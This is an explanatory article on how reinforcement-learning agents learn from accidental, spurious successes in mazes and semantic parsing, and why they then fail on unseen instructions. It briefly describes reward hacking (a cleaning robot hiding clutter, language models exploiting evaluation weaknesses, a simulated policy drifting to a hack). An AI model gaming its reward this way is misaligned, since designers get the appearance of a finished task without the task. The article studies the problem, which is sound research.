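# Spurious actions and accidental success in reinforcement learning: why agents fail on unseen instructions

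## Rewards that cannot tell purposeful from accidental success

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, or *agent*, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a numerical *reward* scores the result, and training makes actions that scored well more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns a positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. Many designers reward only the final outcome because it is easy to check. An agent can then earn the full reward on a particular task by reaching the right result through actions that have little to do with its instruction. This is accidental success, and an agent that has learned from it may fail when the instruction changes.

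### A blind agent in a maze

*Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard small example. An agent in a maze of square cells can step left, right, up or down. It receives a line of text, such as "Right Up Up Right", and earns 1 if it reaches a star and 0 otherwise. The agent is given neither a picture of the maze nor any information about where the star is, so only the text can guide it in a new maze.

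The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action the agent may take. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt. The *training set* is the collection of mazes and instructions the agent practises on. An *unseen instruction* is one that appears only at test time.

Agarwal and colleagues show three trajectories that all reach the star:

- a₁: right, up, up, right
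- a₂: left, right, right, up, up, right
- a₃: up, right, right, up

All three trajectories end two squares to the right of the start and two squares above it, so each earns 1, but only a₁ carries out the instruction. a₂ begins with a pointless step to the left and back, and a₃ takes a different path altogether. Agarwal and colleagues call a₁ a *purposeful* success and a₂ and a₃ *accidental* successes, which earn the reward in this particular maze without doing what the text describes. A trajectory that succeeds accidentally is *spurious*.

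### Three programs for one question

The same thing happens when the agent writes programs instead of walking. In semantic parsing, a system translates a question in ordinary language into a small program, runs it on a table or database, and returns the result as its answer. The question serves as the instruction, and the program, which the agent writes piece by piece, is the trajectory. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right.

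Agarwal and colleagues use a medal table with seven nations. The USA is ranked first with 10 gold and 12 silver medals; China is third with 8 gold and 11 silver. The question is which nation won the most silver medals. Three short programs all return "USA", and only one of them expresses the question. The difference comes out if China's silver medals go up from 11 to 13 and the rest of the table stays as it is:

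| Program | Answer on the original table | Answer if China has 13 silver medals |
|---|---|---|
| Nation in the row with the most silver | USA | China |
| Nation in the row with the most gold | USA | USA |
| Nation in the row with the best rank | USA | USA |

Agarwal and colleagues give examples from WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia tables, where a model trained on the plain success-or-failure reward got the right answer with a spurious program. An accuracy score counts such answers as correct. For "What tree is the most dense in India?" the model's program picked the densest tree in the whole table, which happened to be Indian. For a question about languages with "at least 20,000 speakers" it counted those with more than 20,000, which gave the right answer because no language in the table had exactly 20,000.

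### Sparse and underspecified rewards

A reward is *sparse* when it comes only at the end of a trajectory and is zero for nearly all trajectories. On an open grid, there are 256 ways to take four steps, and six of them end on the star's square. A reward is *underspecified* when trajectories that follow the instruction and some that do not receive the same score. Only one of those six routes follows "Right Up Up Right", but all six earn a reward of 1.

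A reward can be sparse without being underspecified, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a reward given only for the exact sequence right, up, up, right would be even sparser, since only one of 256 routes would succeed, but it would be fully specified. Rewards with both properties are difficult because the agent has to find some success before it can learn anything. Sparse rewards therefore call for a wide search, which also finds more spurious trajectories.

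In the notation of Agarwal and colleagues, x is the instruction or question, a is a trajectory, and R(a) is its reward, either 0 or 1. A(x) is the set of all plausible trajectories for x, and A+(x) is the set of successful ones:

A+(x) = { a in A(x) : R(a) = 1 }

The policy is π(a | x), the probability of trajectory a given x. Written out in full, the reward is R(a | x, y), where y is the side information that settles whether the attempt succeeded: the coordinates of the star, or the right answer to the question. In both examples the reward function compares the end of the trajectory with y and makes no use of the wording of x. The average reward of a policy on x is therefore the total probability it gives to A+(x):

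Σ π(a | x), summed over all a in A+(x)

Moving probability from a₁ to a₃ does not change that sum. On this one maze, a policy that always takes the scrambled route earns the same reward as one that always takes the instructed route.

### A distinction about behaviour

We can distinguish purposeful from accidental success without claiming anything about what the agent meant to do, by asking whether the same way of acting would still succeed if the instruction or the world were different.

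This test is easy to apply to programs, because anyone can run the same program on an altered table. In mazes, the test must be applied to the policy behind the trajectory, because a trajectory is a fixed list of moves, and any fixed list, including a₁, fails in most other mazes. Suppose a policy swaps two words, going up for "Right" and right for "Up". Given "Right Up Up Right", it produces a₃ and reaches the star because the instruction happens to contain two of each word. Given "Right Right Up", it ends on the wrong square.

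A policy that always steps left and back before following the text would produce a₂, and it would still succeed wherever the square to the left is safe and the step limit allows the extra moves. A policy that plays right, up, up, right regardless of the text would produce a₁ here, matching the instruction exactly, but would fail nearly everywhere else. A single success is therefore rather weak evidence about the policy, even when the actions match the instruction step for step.

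The test's result also depends on which changes to the table the tester allows. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, discuss the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" for a table of athletics results, where the answer is Thailand. One spurious program picks the row with the longest time, which happens to be Thailand's. Pasupat and Liang accept as correct a program that picks the first-place row furthest down the table. This program relies on the rows being in date order, but it passes their test because their altered tables keep sorted columns sorted. Agarwal and colleagues are stricter about a similar case. Asked who was the first "oldest living president", their model returned the president in the first row, and they call the program spurious because it assumes the table is sorted by date. Neither verdict is wrong, because the label depends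 on the range of tables the tester decides the program should handle.

### Luck, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Accidental success is different from luck, though the two are easy to confuse. Luck arises in random environments, where the same actions can end well on one attempt and badly on the next. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) addresses the problem this causes for the Decision Transformer and related methods, which learn from recorded attempts by supervised learning and then choose actions to match a target return. Some high returns in the records came from luck, so repeating the actions will not reliably repeat the return. The maze has no such randomness. The agent may have found a₃ by chance while exploring, but a₃ reaches the star in this maze every time, so the accidental success shows up only when the task changes. An environment with random elements can produce both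 luck and accidental success.

Reward hacking is more closely related. It occurs when an agent earns a high reward without producing the result its designer wanted. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a study of language models that run code and edit files, describes it as gaining high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the task.

Reward hacking produces a bad result in the training task itself, whereas accidental success produces a good result there and causes harm later. Dharna and colleagues' cleaning robot is an example of reward hacking. Its reward is based on visible clutter, so it hides things in the wrong cabinets and under tables without making the house clean. In the cases of accidental success, the maze agent that takes a₃ does reach the star, and "USA" is the right answer to the question about silver medals.

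Accidental success and reward hacking overlap when the designer cares how the agent reaches the goal as well as whether it does. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare a proxy reward, which is used in training, with a true reward that captures what the designer wants. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Suppose the proxy reward is given for reaching the star by any route, and the true reward only for reaching it by the instructed route. A policy that takes a₁ half the time and gets lost the other half earns 0.5 on both. A policy that always takes a₃ earns 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so the maze reward is hackable by this definition. Agarwal and colleagues also warn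 that underspecified rewards may lead to reward hacking in deployed systems.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues a wrong goal in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner bot always visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When the experimenters substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward. Shah and colleagues define the failure by behaviour, so the agent need not have an inner representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it.

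Accidental success happens in a training task, while goal misgeneralisation is a failure under new conditions in which the agent remains competent. When Shah and colleagues flipped the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they do not count as goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction and add that agents whose training lacks variety tend to memorise simple action sequences that fail when conditions change. Learning from accidental success can lead to either kind of failure. The policy that confuses "Right" with "Up" walks steadily to the wrong square, which looks like a wrong goal, while a policy that has memorised a list of moves may walk into a trap.

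A reward can be correct for every outcome in training and still not distinguish between behaviours that lead to the same outcome. Shah and colleagues regard the feedback in the sphere task as correct because it rewarded only the right order. But the agent got the same reward whether it worked out the order or copied the bot. The maze reward is also correct in this sense, because reaching the star is still the goal at test time.

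### From answers to programs

Early statistical systems for semantic parsing learned from questions that experts had paired with hand-written programs, which were expensive to produce. *Driving Semantic Parsing from the World's Response* (Clarke, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2010) trained a system without these programs. The system wrote a program for a question about US geography, ran it, and received +1 if the answer was right and −1 otherwise. The better of the paper's two algorithms answered 73.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with 80.4% for the same model trained on 250 hand-written programs. That algorithm treated a program that earned +1 as the best one for its question and all competing programs as worse, and it had no step for checking whether the program had reached the right answer by coincidence.

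The system in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2011) also learned from question-answer pairs, treating the program as a hidden variable between the question and the answer. On two standard benchmarks it beat the best existing systems, including some that had learned from hand-written programs. Supervision by answers clearly worked, and it scaled. However, the survey *Toward Code Generation* (2021) notes that this weaker signal lets in programs that produce the correct response without the correct meaning.

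Accidental success became a bigger problem as the programming languages became more expressive. Pasupat and Liang allowed a much wider range of programs than earlier systems, and found an average of about 25,000 per question that returned the right answer. They called all of these *consistent* and divided them into correct and spurious. Many were harmless variants, since an expressive language offers many ways to compute the same thing, but a learner trained only on answers cannot distinguish these from programs that return the right answer by accident.

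In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) treated writing a program as a reinforcement learning problem, a sequence of decisions with a reward of 1 at the end if the output is right and 0 if it is not. Their data also had at least 1,600 successful programs per example on average, almost all of them spurious. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (2018) states that picking spurious programs as positive examples can greatly harm a parser. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) still lists such programs among the major challenges of the task.

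In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues extended the problem from semantic parsing to any agent that receives a complex input and gets only success-or-failure feedback. In a maze, they could control how many spurious trajectories the agent learned from, which had not been possible with question-answering data. In a blog post, Agarwal and Norouzi (2019) predicted that an agent that learns spurious actions in training "is likely to fail when provided with unseen instructions". Their maze results support this. The success rate in new mazes was 69.8% after training that included spurious routes and 92.6% after training on the instructed routes alone.

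## How training finds accidental successes and strengthens them

An agent that has not yet learned what the words mean can find the star only by trying moves. On the open grid, six four-move routes lead to the star, and only one of them follows the instruction. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of six moves, 120 end on the star, but 24 of these already reach it after four moves, when the attempt would have stopped. The other 96 first reach the star on the sixth move, including a₂, the route that starts with a step to the left and back. An agent limited to six moves therefore has 102 routes to the reward, and 101 of them are accidental.

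An agent that picks every move at random takes any particular four-move route with probability 1/256 and any particular six-move route with probability 1/4,096. The six short routes together have a probability of about 2.3%, and so do the 96 long ones. About one attempt in 21 succeeds, and only one success in 12 follows the instruction, so the first success the agent learns from will probably be accidental. A limit of eight moves adds another 1,360 routes and lowers the share of successes that follow the instruction to about one in 17.

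The instructed route at least has the advantage that no other route is shorter. A program that expresses the whole instruction often lacks this advantage, because it tends to be longer than one that gets the right result by coincidence.

### The SCONE task

Guu and colleagues studied this problem on SCONE, a dataset of instructions that change a small simulated world. It has three domains:

- SCENE: people in coloured shirts and hats stand on a stage with ten positions, and the instructions make them enter, leave, move or swap hats.
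- ALCHEMY: the instructions pour, drain and mix coloured chemicals in seven beakers.
- TANGRAMS: the instructions add, remove and swap shapes in a row.

Each domain has roughly 3,700 training examples and 900 test examples. Each example contains a starting world, five consecutive instructions, and the correct world after each instruction. It does not include a program, so the learner has to find ones that produce the correct world.

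One SCENE instruction tells the man in the yellow hat to move to the left of the woman in blue. Guu and colleagues show two programs that earn the reward:

- Correct: `move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))`
- Spurious: `move(hasShirt(red), 1)`

The spurious program moves the person in the red shirt to position 1. In this world, that person is also the man in the yellow hat, and position 1 is the correct destination. A model that learns from this success will start to associate "man in the yellow hat" with red shirts.

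A SCENE program can pick out a person by hat, shirt or position, and give the destination as a number or as a place next to somebody. Each way of choosing the person combines with each way of choosing the place, and every further instruction multiplies the number of possible programs. SCENE has more than 10¹⁵ well-formed programs. This variety accounts for the 1,600 or more successful programs per example mentioned earlier. Guu and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in a general-purpose programming language such as Python.

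### Why the search favours short programs

The model writes a program one symbol, or *token*, at a time, with each function after the things it applies to. The spurious program above has four tokens (red, hasShirt, 1, move), and the correct one has six (yellow, hasHat, blue, hasShirt, leftOf, move). Suppose an untrained policy chooses among ten equally likely tokens at every step. The spurious program then has a probability of one in 10,000 and the correct one has a probability of one in a million, so the two extra tokens make the correct program 100 times less likely. Guu and colleagues report that their near-uniform starting policies favoured short programs by orders of magnitude.

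This matters more because the policy also directs the search. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, samples programs from the current policy, runs them, and makes the ones that earned a reward more likely. Guu and colleagues drew 32 programs at a time. Suppose a spurious program has a probability of 0.10 and the correct one 0.001. A sample of 32 includes the spurious program about 97% of the time and misses the correct one about 97% of the time.

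The spurious program then becomes more probable, so the next sample is likely to contain more copies of it. If a round doesn't sample the correct program, training doesn't reinforce it, and its probability may even fall because the probabilities must add up to one. The next round repeats this process with a slightly larger gap between the two programs. A spurious program usually gains this early advantage because an example has many spurious programs and only a few correct ones.

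Beam search is more systematic. It extends many partial programs in parallel, one token at a time, and after each token keeps only the B most probable under the policy, where B is the *beam width*. When one program has nearly all the probability, a random sample consists mostly of copies of that program, whereas a beam still has room for B − 1 others. But a correct program drops out as soon as the part generated so far ranks below the top B. Because ordinary beam search is deterministic, the program will drop out every time until the policy changes.

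### Adding chance to the search

Guu and colleagues proposed *randomised beam search*, which fills the B places in the beam one by one. With probability ε, it picks a random continuation from those that remain, and otherwise it picks the most likely one. An unlikely beginning can then stay in the beam long enough to become a complete program and receive a reward.

The table gives the percentage of test examples in which the model produced the right final world after all five instructions. Each figure is the median of five training runs.

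| Search | Beam width | ALCHEMY | TANGRAMS | SCENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32 | 23.2 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary | 128 | 46.4 | 28.6 | 13.9 |
| Randomised, ε = 0.05 | 32 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 23.0 |
| Randomised, ε = 0.15 | 32 | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Randomised, ε = 0.25 | 32 | 48.6 | 27.3 | 35.7 |

With ε at 0.15, randomised search beat ordinary search in all three domains, even when the ordinary search had a beam four times as wide. The difference was largest in SCENE, where randomised search reached 33.5% accuracy and ordinary search 13.9%. Widening the ordinary beam lowered accuracy in SCENE. Guu and colleagues do not explain that drop, but a wider beam lets in more spurious programs and may still miss the correct one. Too much randomness can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 34.3% to 27.3% in TANGRAMS when ε rose from 0.15 to 0.25.

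These scores depend only on the final world, so a spurious program can also pass at test time. Guu and colleagues trained the model on pieces of one or two instructions, cut from longer examples, but tested it on five. A program is less likely to be right by coincidence over five instructions, so the test scores are a better, though still imperfect, guide to purposeful success than the training reward.

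### How much weight each success receives

Even when the search finds both the correct program and the spurious one, and both earn a reward of 1, the update can still favour the spurious program.

Write P(x) for the average reward on instruction x, which is the total probability the policy gives to A+(x), the set of successful programs.

Training changes the network's parameters in the direction that raises P(x) fastest, which is its gradient, ∇P(x). The gradient of any probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so:

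∇P(x) = Σ π(a | x) ∇log π(a | x), summed over all a in A+(x)

Each term in the sum pushes one successful program upwards. The factor in front is the program's *gradient weight*, q(a), and under the expected-reward objective it is the program's current probability:

q(a) = π(a | x)

Semantic parsing traditionally used a different objective, maximum marginal likelihood, which raises the logarithm of P(x) instead of P(x) itself. The gradient of log P(x) is ∇P(x) divided by P(x), so the weight becomes:

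q(a) = π(a | x) / P(x)

Over a whole training set, reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the P(x) values, while marginal likelihood maximises their product. Dividing by P(x) makes the weights on each example add up to 1, so an example whose successes are all very unlikely counts as much as an easy one. The division doesn't change the ratio between the weights of two programs for the same example.

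Guu and colleagues added an exponent, β, to change that ratio. They call the result a *meritocratic* update:

q_β(a) = q(a)^β / Σ q(b)^β, summed over all b in A+(x)

Here q is the marginal-likelihood weight. A β of 1 leaves q unchanged, and a β of 0 gives every successful program the same weight. In practice the sums cover only the successful programs the search has found.

Take the spurious program with probability 0.10 and the correct one with probability 0.001, and suppose that the search has found no other successes. The weights are:

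| Rule | Spurious program | Correct program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.10 | 0.001 | 100 to 1 |
| Marginal likelihood (β = 1) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 to 1 |
| Smoothed, β = 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Smoothed, β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |

Under the first two rules, about 99% of the update goes to the spurious program. A higher learning rate does not help, because it also enlarges the step towards the spurious program. Guu and colleagues note that the correct program may never become as likely as the spurious one, unless updates from other training examples raise its probability.

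Setting β = 0 gives every successful program in the beam equal weight, so a correct program no longer gets less weight because it started out unlikely. It can still be outnumbered by spurious programs. If the beam holds 30 spurious successes and one correct one, the correct program gets 1/31 of the weight.

### Results with different weights

Guu and colleagues compared these rules using randomised beam search, with ε set to 0.15 and a beam width of 32. The scores are again for five instructions.

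| Gradient weight | ALCHEMY | TANGRAMS | SCENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Marginal likelihood (β = 1) | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| β = 0.25 | 48.9 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| β = 0 | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

Equal weights raised accuracy in SCENE from 33.5% to 42.4% but lowered it in TANGRAMS from 34.3% to 23.5%. In ALCHEMY, the choice of β made little difference to final accuracy, although β = 0 reached 60% accuracy on the validation set in half the training time. Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with β, since β = 0.25 did worse in SCENE than either extreme.

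The results probably split because TANGRAMS programs can refer to a shape only by its position, which leaves fewer ways to pick the right shape for the wrong reason. Equal weights therefore help little, and they discard what the policy has learned about which programs are plausible. Guu and colleagues argue that a low β helps early in training, when the policy is a poor guide, but reduces accuracy later. They suggest raising β towards 1 during training, but did not test this.

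The expected-reward objective can produce better results than the near-zero scores in the first row. REINFORCE, which optimizes the same objective with random samples instead of a beam, scored 44.6% in ALCHEMY, 37.3% in TANGRAMS and 33.9% in SCENE. However, it made no progress without extra random exploration, and Guu and colleagues point out that this exploration also evens out the weights.

Their full system, with the best settings for each domain, reached 46.2% accuracy in SCENE, compared with 32.5% for ordinary beam search with marginal likelihood. Some of that gain came from changing the network's input. Most versions of the model received the last four tokens of the program so far, but the SCENE version received the objects and values that the program had already computed. In a separate comparison, this change alone raised accuracy from 33.5% to 43.1%. Guu and colleagues suggest that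 the change limits the damage from accidental success: if a program picks out the right person by the wrong description, the model can still learn the remaining steps properly, because its input contains the person and not the description.

In one training example, the instruction sends a man in a purple shirt and red hat to the place just right of a man in a red shirt and yellow hat. After training with the standard method, ordinary beam search with marginal likelihood, the model gave a probability of 0.887 to a program that moves the second person to position 2. This program gets the right result but ignores both men's clothes. The next five programs moved the same person to various wrong positions, and none of the six matched the instruction's meaning.

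Guu and colleagues' system spread its probability more widely than the standard model did. Its most likely program had a probability of only 0.122, but three of its top six were correct. The standard model received the higher average reward on this example. On the test set, the standard model referred to people only by position, while Guu and colleagues' system had also learned to identify them by their shirts and hats.

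### How the starting policy decides the outcome

Guu and colleagues trained small networks from random starting values, with no pretraining apart from a fixed set of word vectors. A modern language model starts reinforcement learning after extensive training on text, so its policy is far from uniform and the argument about short programs does not directly apply. The feedback between probability and update still occurs, however. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning in language models, derives the same effect for REINFORCE, where the likelier of two actions with equal reward receives the larger update.

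A toy model that the research group Geodesic published in July 2026 shows where this leads. The policy chooses among three options. Options 1 and 2 earn the same reward, and option 3 earns less. We can think of option 1 as a spurious way to succeed, option 2 as the instructed way, and option 3 as failure. Each option has an adjustable score, η, and its probability is a *softmax* of the scores:

πᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σ e^(ηⱼ), summed over all options j

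If r̄ is the policy's current average reward, gradient ascent on expected reward changes each score at the rate:

dηᵢ/dt = πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

The second factor, the *advantage*, measures how much better the option is than the average, and it is the same for options 1 and 2. The first factor is the option's own probability. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the change in the ratio between the two successful options, where r is the reward they share:

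d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(r − r̄)

If option 1 starts ahead, the right-hand side is positive as long as some attempts fail, so option 1's lead keeps growing. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any number of options, and that every option with less than the best reward shrinks towards zero.

The size of the effect is easy to work out when the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Two quantities stay constant throughout training: the sum of the three scores, and the difference between e^(−η₂) and e^(−η₁). Together they fix the probabilities at every success rate:

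| | At the start | At 90% success | At 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small head start: option 1 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Small head start: option 2 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Large head start: option 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Large head start: option 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

A lead of three to two grows to about twelve to one by the time the policy succeeds 99% of the time. In the second case, which uses the probabilities from the earlier example, the instructed option's probability barely rises while the success rate climbs from 10% to 90%, and it falls after that. Swapping the starting probabilities of options 1 and 2 would swap the results, even with the same rewards.

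Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leading option eventually takes all of the probability, but in this three-option case it does. The failing option's score falls without limit, so the sum of the other two scores rises without limit. The difference between e^(−η₂) and e^(−η₁) is fixed, which keeps the trailing option's score from rising beyond a certain point, so the leading option's score must rise without limit.

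Chance can give one option an early lead. Geodesic also simulated training on small samples, as in practice, with the two successful options exactly level at the start. Individual runs drifted towards one option or the other depending on the first few samples. Larger samples and smaller steps reduced the spread between runs.

A head start matters less when the rewards differ. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest attempts succeeded on 80% of tasks and a hack succeeded on all of them. When the hack began with a low enough probability, the policy learned the honest approach first, but longer training moved it to the hack. In this model, enough training always leads the policy to the option with the higher reward. It would therefore learn the instructed behaviour if that earned even slightly more than the spurious one, but an underspecified reward scores both the same.

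### Does training enlarge the lead or only preserve it?

Geodesic warns that toy models are no proof that language models behave this way, and the result does depend on the update rule. Barzdukas and colleagues note that *natural* gradient ascent, which adjusts each step for its effect on the probabilities, leads to a different equation:

dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types spread through a population. Under this rule, the ratio between two equally rewarded options never changes, so a lead of three to two stays three to two however long training lasts. The instructed behaviour still fails to catch up, but training does not eliminate it.

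The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides some support for the replicator equation in language models. It uses the equation to predict how behaviours change during reinforcement learning, based on how common each behaviour is beforehand and how much the reward favours it. With one constant fitted to a single run, the predicted gains in each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. This supports the view that the starting policy shapes the outcome. However, the predictions concern how far the reward will rise, so they don't show what happens to two behaviours with the same reward.

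A grid experiment gives more direct evidence that training can widen an early lead. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) placed two equally rewarded goals on a grid, with 35 routes to one and seven to the other. They trained the agent with GRPO, a common method for language models that compares each attempt with others at the same task, and added a bonus for keeping the policy varied. The agent found both goals early on, but by the end of training nearly all of its attempts went to the goal with 35 routes. Since it had already found the second goal, the updates caused the loss. Accidental routes in the maze have the same kind of numerical advantage, outnumbering the instructed route by 101 to one.

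Sinha and colleagues call such collapse inevitable when maximising expected reward, whatever the optimisation algorithm. That claim is too strong for equal rewards, because the replicator equation also maximises expected reward but keeps the ratio fixed. Their remedy, which is close to the β = 0 rule, divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the current group of attempts, so a rare success gets more credit than a common one. In the toy model with rewards of 1 and 0, the two rules differ only in step size, and both move the successful options towards equal probability.

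With this change, the agent kept visiting both goals. It also helped a language model, Gemma 3 4B, on puzzles with many valid answers. On puzzles about logical expressions, the model found 60.7% of the valid answers after the modified training, compared with 9.5% after ordinary GRPO.

Whether a method helps against accidental success depends on what it counts as an outcome. Sinha and colleagues count end states. All 102 routes in the opening example end on the same star, so they would all receive the same correction, and the instructed route would gain no advantage over the others. In the two-goal experiment, the corrected agent still settled on a few paths to each goal. The β = 0 rule counts programs, so it can help a correct program against a spurious one with the same result.

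Both problems that Guu and colleagues described reappear in recent work on language models. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reviews studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning do better on a single attempt, but the original models solve more problems when given many attempts. Some of the studies attribute the lost solutions to small samples, which miss the rare successes on hard questions. Others attribute them to updates that strengthen solutions the model was already likely to produce. The studies examine the loss of correct solutions and do not separate purposeful from accidental success.

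Barzdukas and colleagues come closer to that distinction in an experiment with Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They first trained the model to imitate a mixture of three policies for answering multiple-choice questions labelled by year. One policy (80% of the training examples) answers questions labelled 2024 and refuses later ones, another (15%) answers up to 2025, and the last (5%) answers up to 2026.

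Barzdukas and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning using only questions labelled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer these questions, so they earned the same reward. After training, the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time and the 2026 policy at most 19%. The 2026 policy also answers questions labelled 2026, but it was rarer at the start, and the trained model still did poorly on those questions. The experiment shows that a language model can end up relying on the policy that was initially more common, even when an equally rewarded policy would work on more questions. Because the researchers planted both policies deliberately, it does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

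## Why behaviour learned from accidental success fails on a new instruction

Many different policies can earn the full reward on every training instruction, so the reward gives no basis for choosing among them. These policies act differently on a new instruction, and only some of them reach the goal.

An agent that learned from accidental success can score as well in training as one that did not. In Agarwal and colleagues' maze experiment, all the agents, including those that had learned from spurious routes, succeeded in about 100% of their training mazes, and a gap between them appeared only in new mazes.

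### Two swapped words

On an open grid, the policy that swaps "Right" and "Up" does the following:

| Instruction | Position of the star | Moves of the swapped policy | Where it ends | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right Up Up Right | 2 right, 2 up | up, right, right, up | 2 right, 2 up | 1 |
| Right Right Right Up Up Up | 3 right, 3 up | up, up, up, right, right, right | 3 right, 3 up | 1 |
| Right Right Right Up | 3 right, 1 up | up, up, up, right | 1 right, 3 up | 0 |

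If an instruction contains "Right" r times and "Up" u times, the star is r squares to the right and u squares up. The swapped policy ends u squares to the right and r squares up, so on an open grid it succeeds whenever r = u and fails otherwise.

There are 16 four-word instructions using "Right" and "Up", and six of them have two of each. If the training set came only from those six, a policy that swapped the two words would still earn the full reward, however long training lasted. A random selection would expose the swap quickly, since the chance that five random instructions are all balanced is (6/16)⁵, or less than 1%. A single "Right Right Right Up" in training would have ruled out the swapped reading, because a policy that applied it throughout could no longer earn the full reward. A neural network could still keep the swap for balanced instructions and memorise the exception, but it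 would then need one more rule than the correct reading does.

The words that training leaves out matter too. If each of the four words stands for a different move, there are 24 possible readings. "Right Up Up Right" fits four of them: "Right" and "Up" can be correct or swapped, and in either case "Left" and "Down" can be correct or swapped. Adding "Right Right Right Up" leaves two readings, and adding "Left Left" leaves only the correct one. These three instructions are enough to determine what all four words mean, but a thousand instructions that use only "Right" and "Up", equally often in each, would still leave four readings.

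More varied instructions expose some wrong readings, but exposing others takes more varied worlds. On an open grid, for example, the order of the moves doesn't affect where they end, so a policy that carries out the moves in every instruction in reverse order always reaches the star. It can fail only if there is a wall or a trap on the reversed route.

### Three ways to fail

The swapped policy follows a *consistent wrong rule*, one that fits all the training tasks but differs from the instruction elsewhere. A policy can also fail because it has *memorised routes*, storing a separate list of moves for each training instruction with no rule to connect them. Or it can *disregard* the instruction and act the same way whatever the text. These failures leave different traces in the scores:

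| | Training score | Score on unseen instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised routes | Full, if the network can store them all | About as good as guessing |
| Consistent wrong rule | Full | Full where the rule happens to give the right result, zero elsewhere |
| Disregard | Full only if one behaviour suits every training task, otherwise low | Close to the training score if the tasks are of the same kind |

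An average test score may not distinguish the swapped policy from one that guesses well. The swapped policy would succeed on 37.5% of the 16 four-word instructions, and a policy that guesses well could score about the same. Scoring balanced and unbalanced instructions separately reveals the difference, because the swapped policy scores 100% on the balanced ones and 0% on the unbalanced ones.

It is easy to accidentally train an agent to ignore its instructions. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of grid-world tasks in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". In the simplest level, the room contains only one object, so an agent can earn the full reward without understanding any language. Such an agent would fail as soon as a second object appeared.

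If no single behaviour suits all the training tasks, an agent that ignores its instructions gets a stable but low score. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) describes agents that did almost equally well on the original instructions and on unseen variants, but completed only a small, fixed subset of the instructions. The paper concludes that their actions did not depend on what the instruction meant. A small gap between training and test scores therefore suggests good generalisation only if the scores are high.

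Policies can also ignore part of an instruction. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) used a room with ten objects, each with a shade, size, colour and type. An instruction such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball" mentions all four attributes, but on average 1.7 of them were enough to identify the right object. A policy that never learned the size words could still succeed in many of these rooms, but it would fail when the right object differed from another only in size.

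### Three spurious programs on altered tables

The three spurious programs that Agarwal and colleagues list from WikiTableQuestions are consistent rules, since each follows the same procedure on any suitable table. For each question, a second model, trained with an additional learned reward, wrote a program that does express the question. Both programs gave the right answer on the original table, but one change to the table is enough to separate them:

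| Question | Spurious program | Program that expresses the question | Change that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the first "oldest living president"? | President in the first row | President in the row with the earliest date | Reverse the order of the rows |
| Which tree is the most dense in India? | Densest tree in the table | Densest tree among the rows for India | Add a denser tree that grows only in Brazil |
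| How many languages have at least 20,000 speakers? | Count those with more than 20,000 | Count those with 20,000 or more | Give one language exactly 20,000 speakers |

After these changes, the first spurious program returns the most recent president to hold the distinction, the second returns the Brazilian tree, and the third returns a count that is one too low. The second program also shows partial disregard, because the words "in India" have no effect on it.

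How often each program fails depends on how often new tables contain the feature that separates it from the correct program. Many tables are not in date order, and the densest tree listed in a table often grows outside India. Speaker counts are rarely exactly 20,000, so the third program would give the right answer on nearly every similar table.

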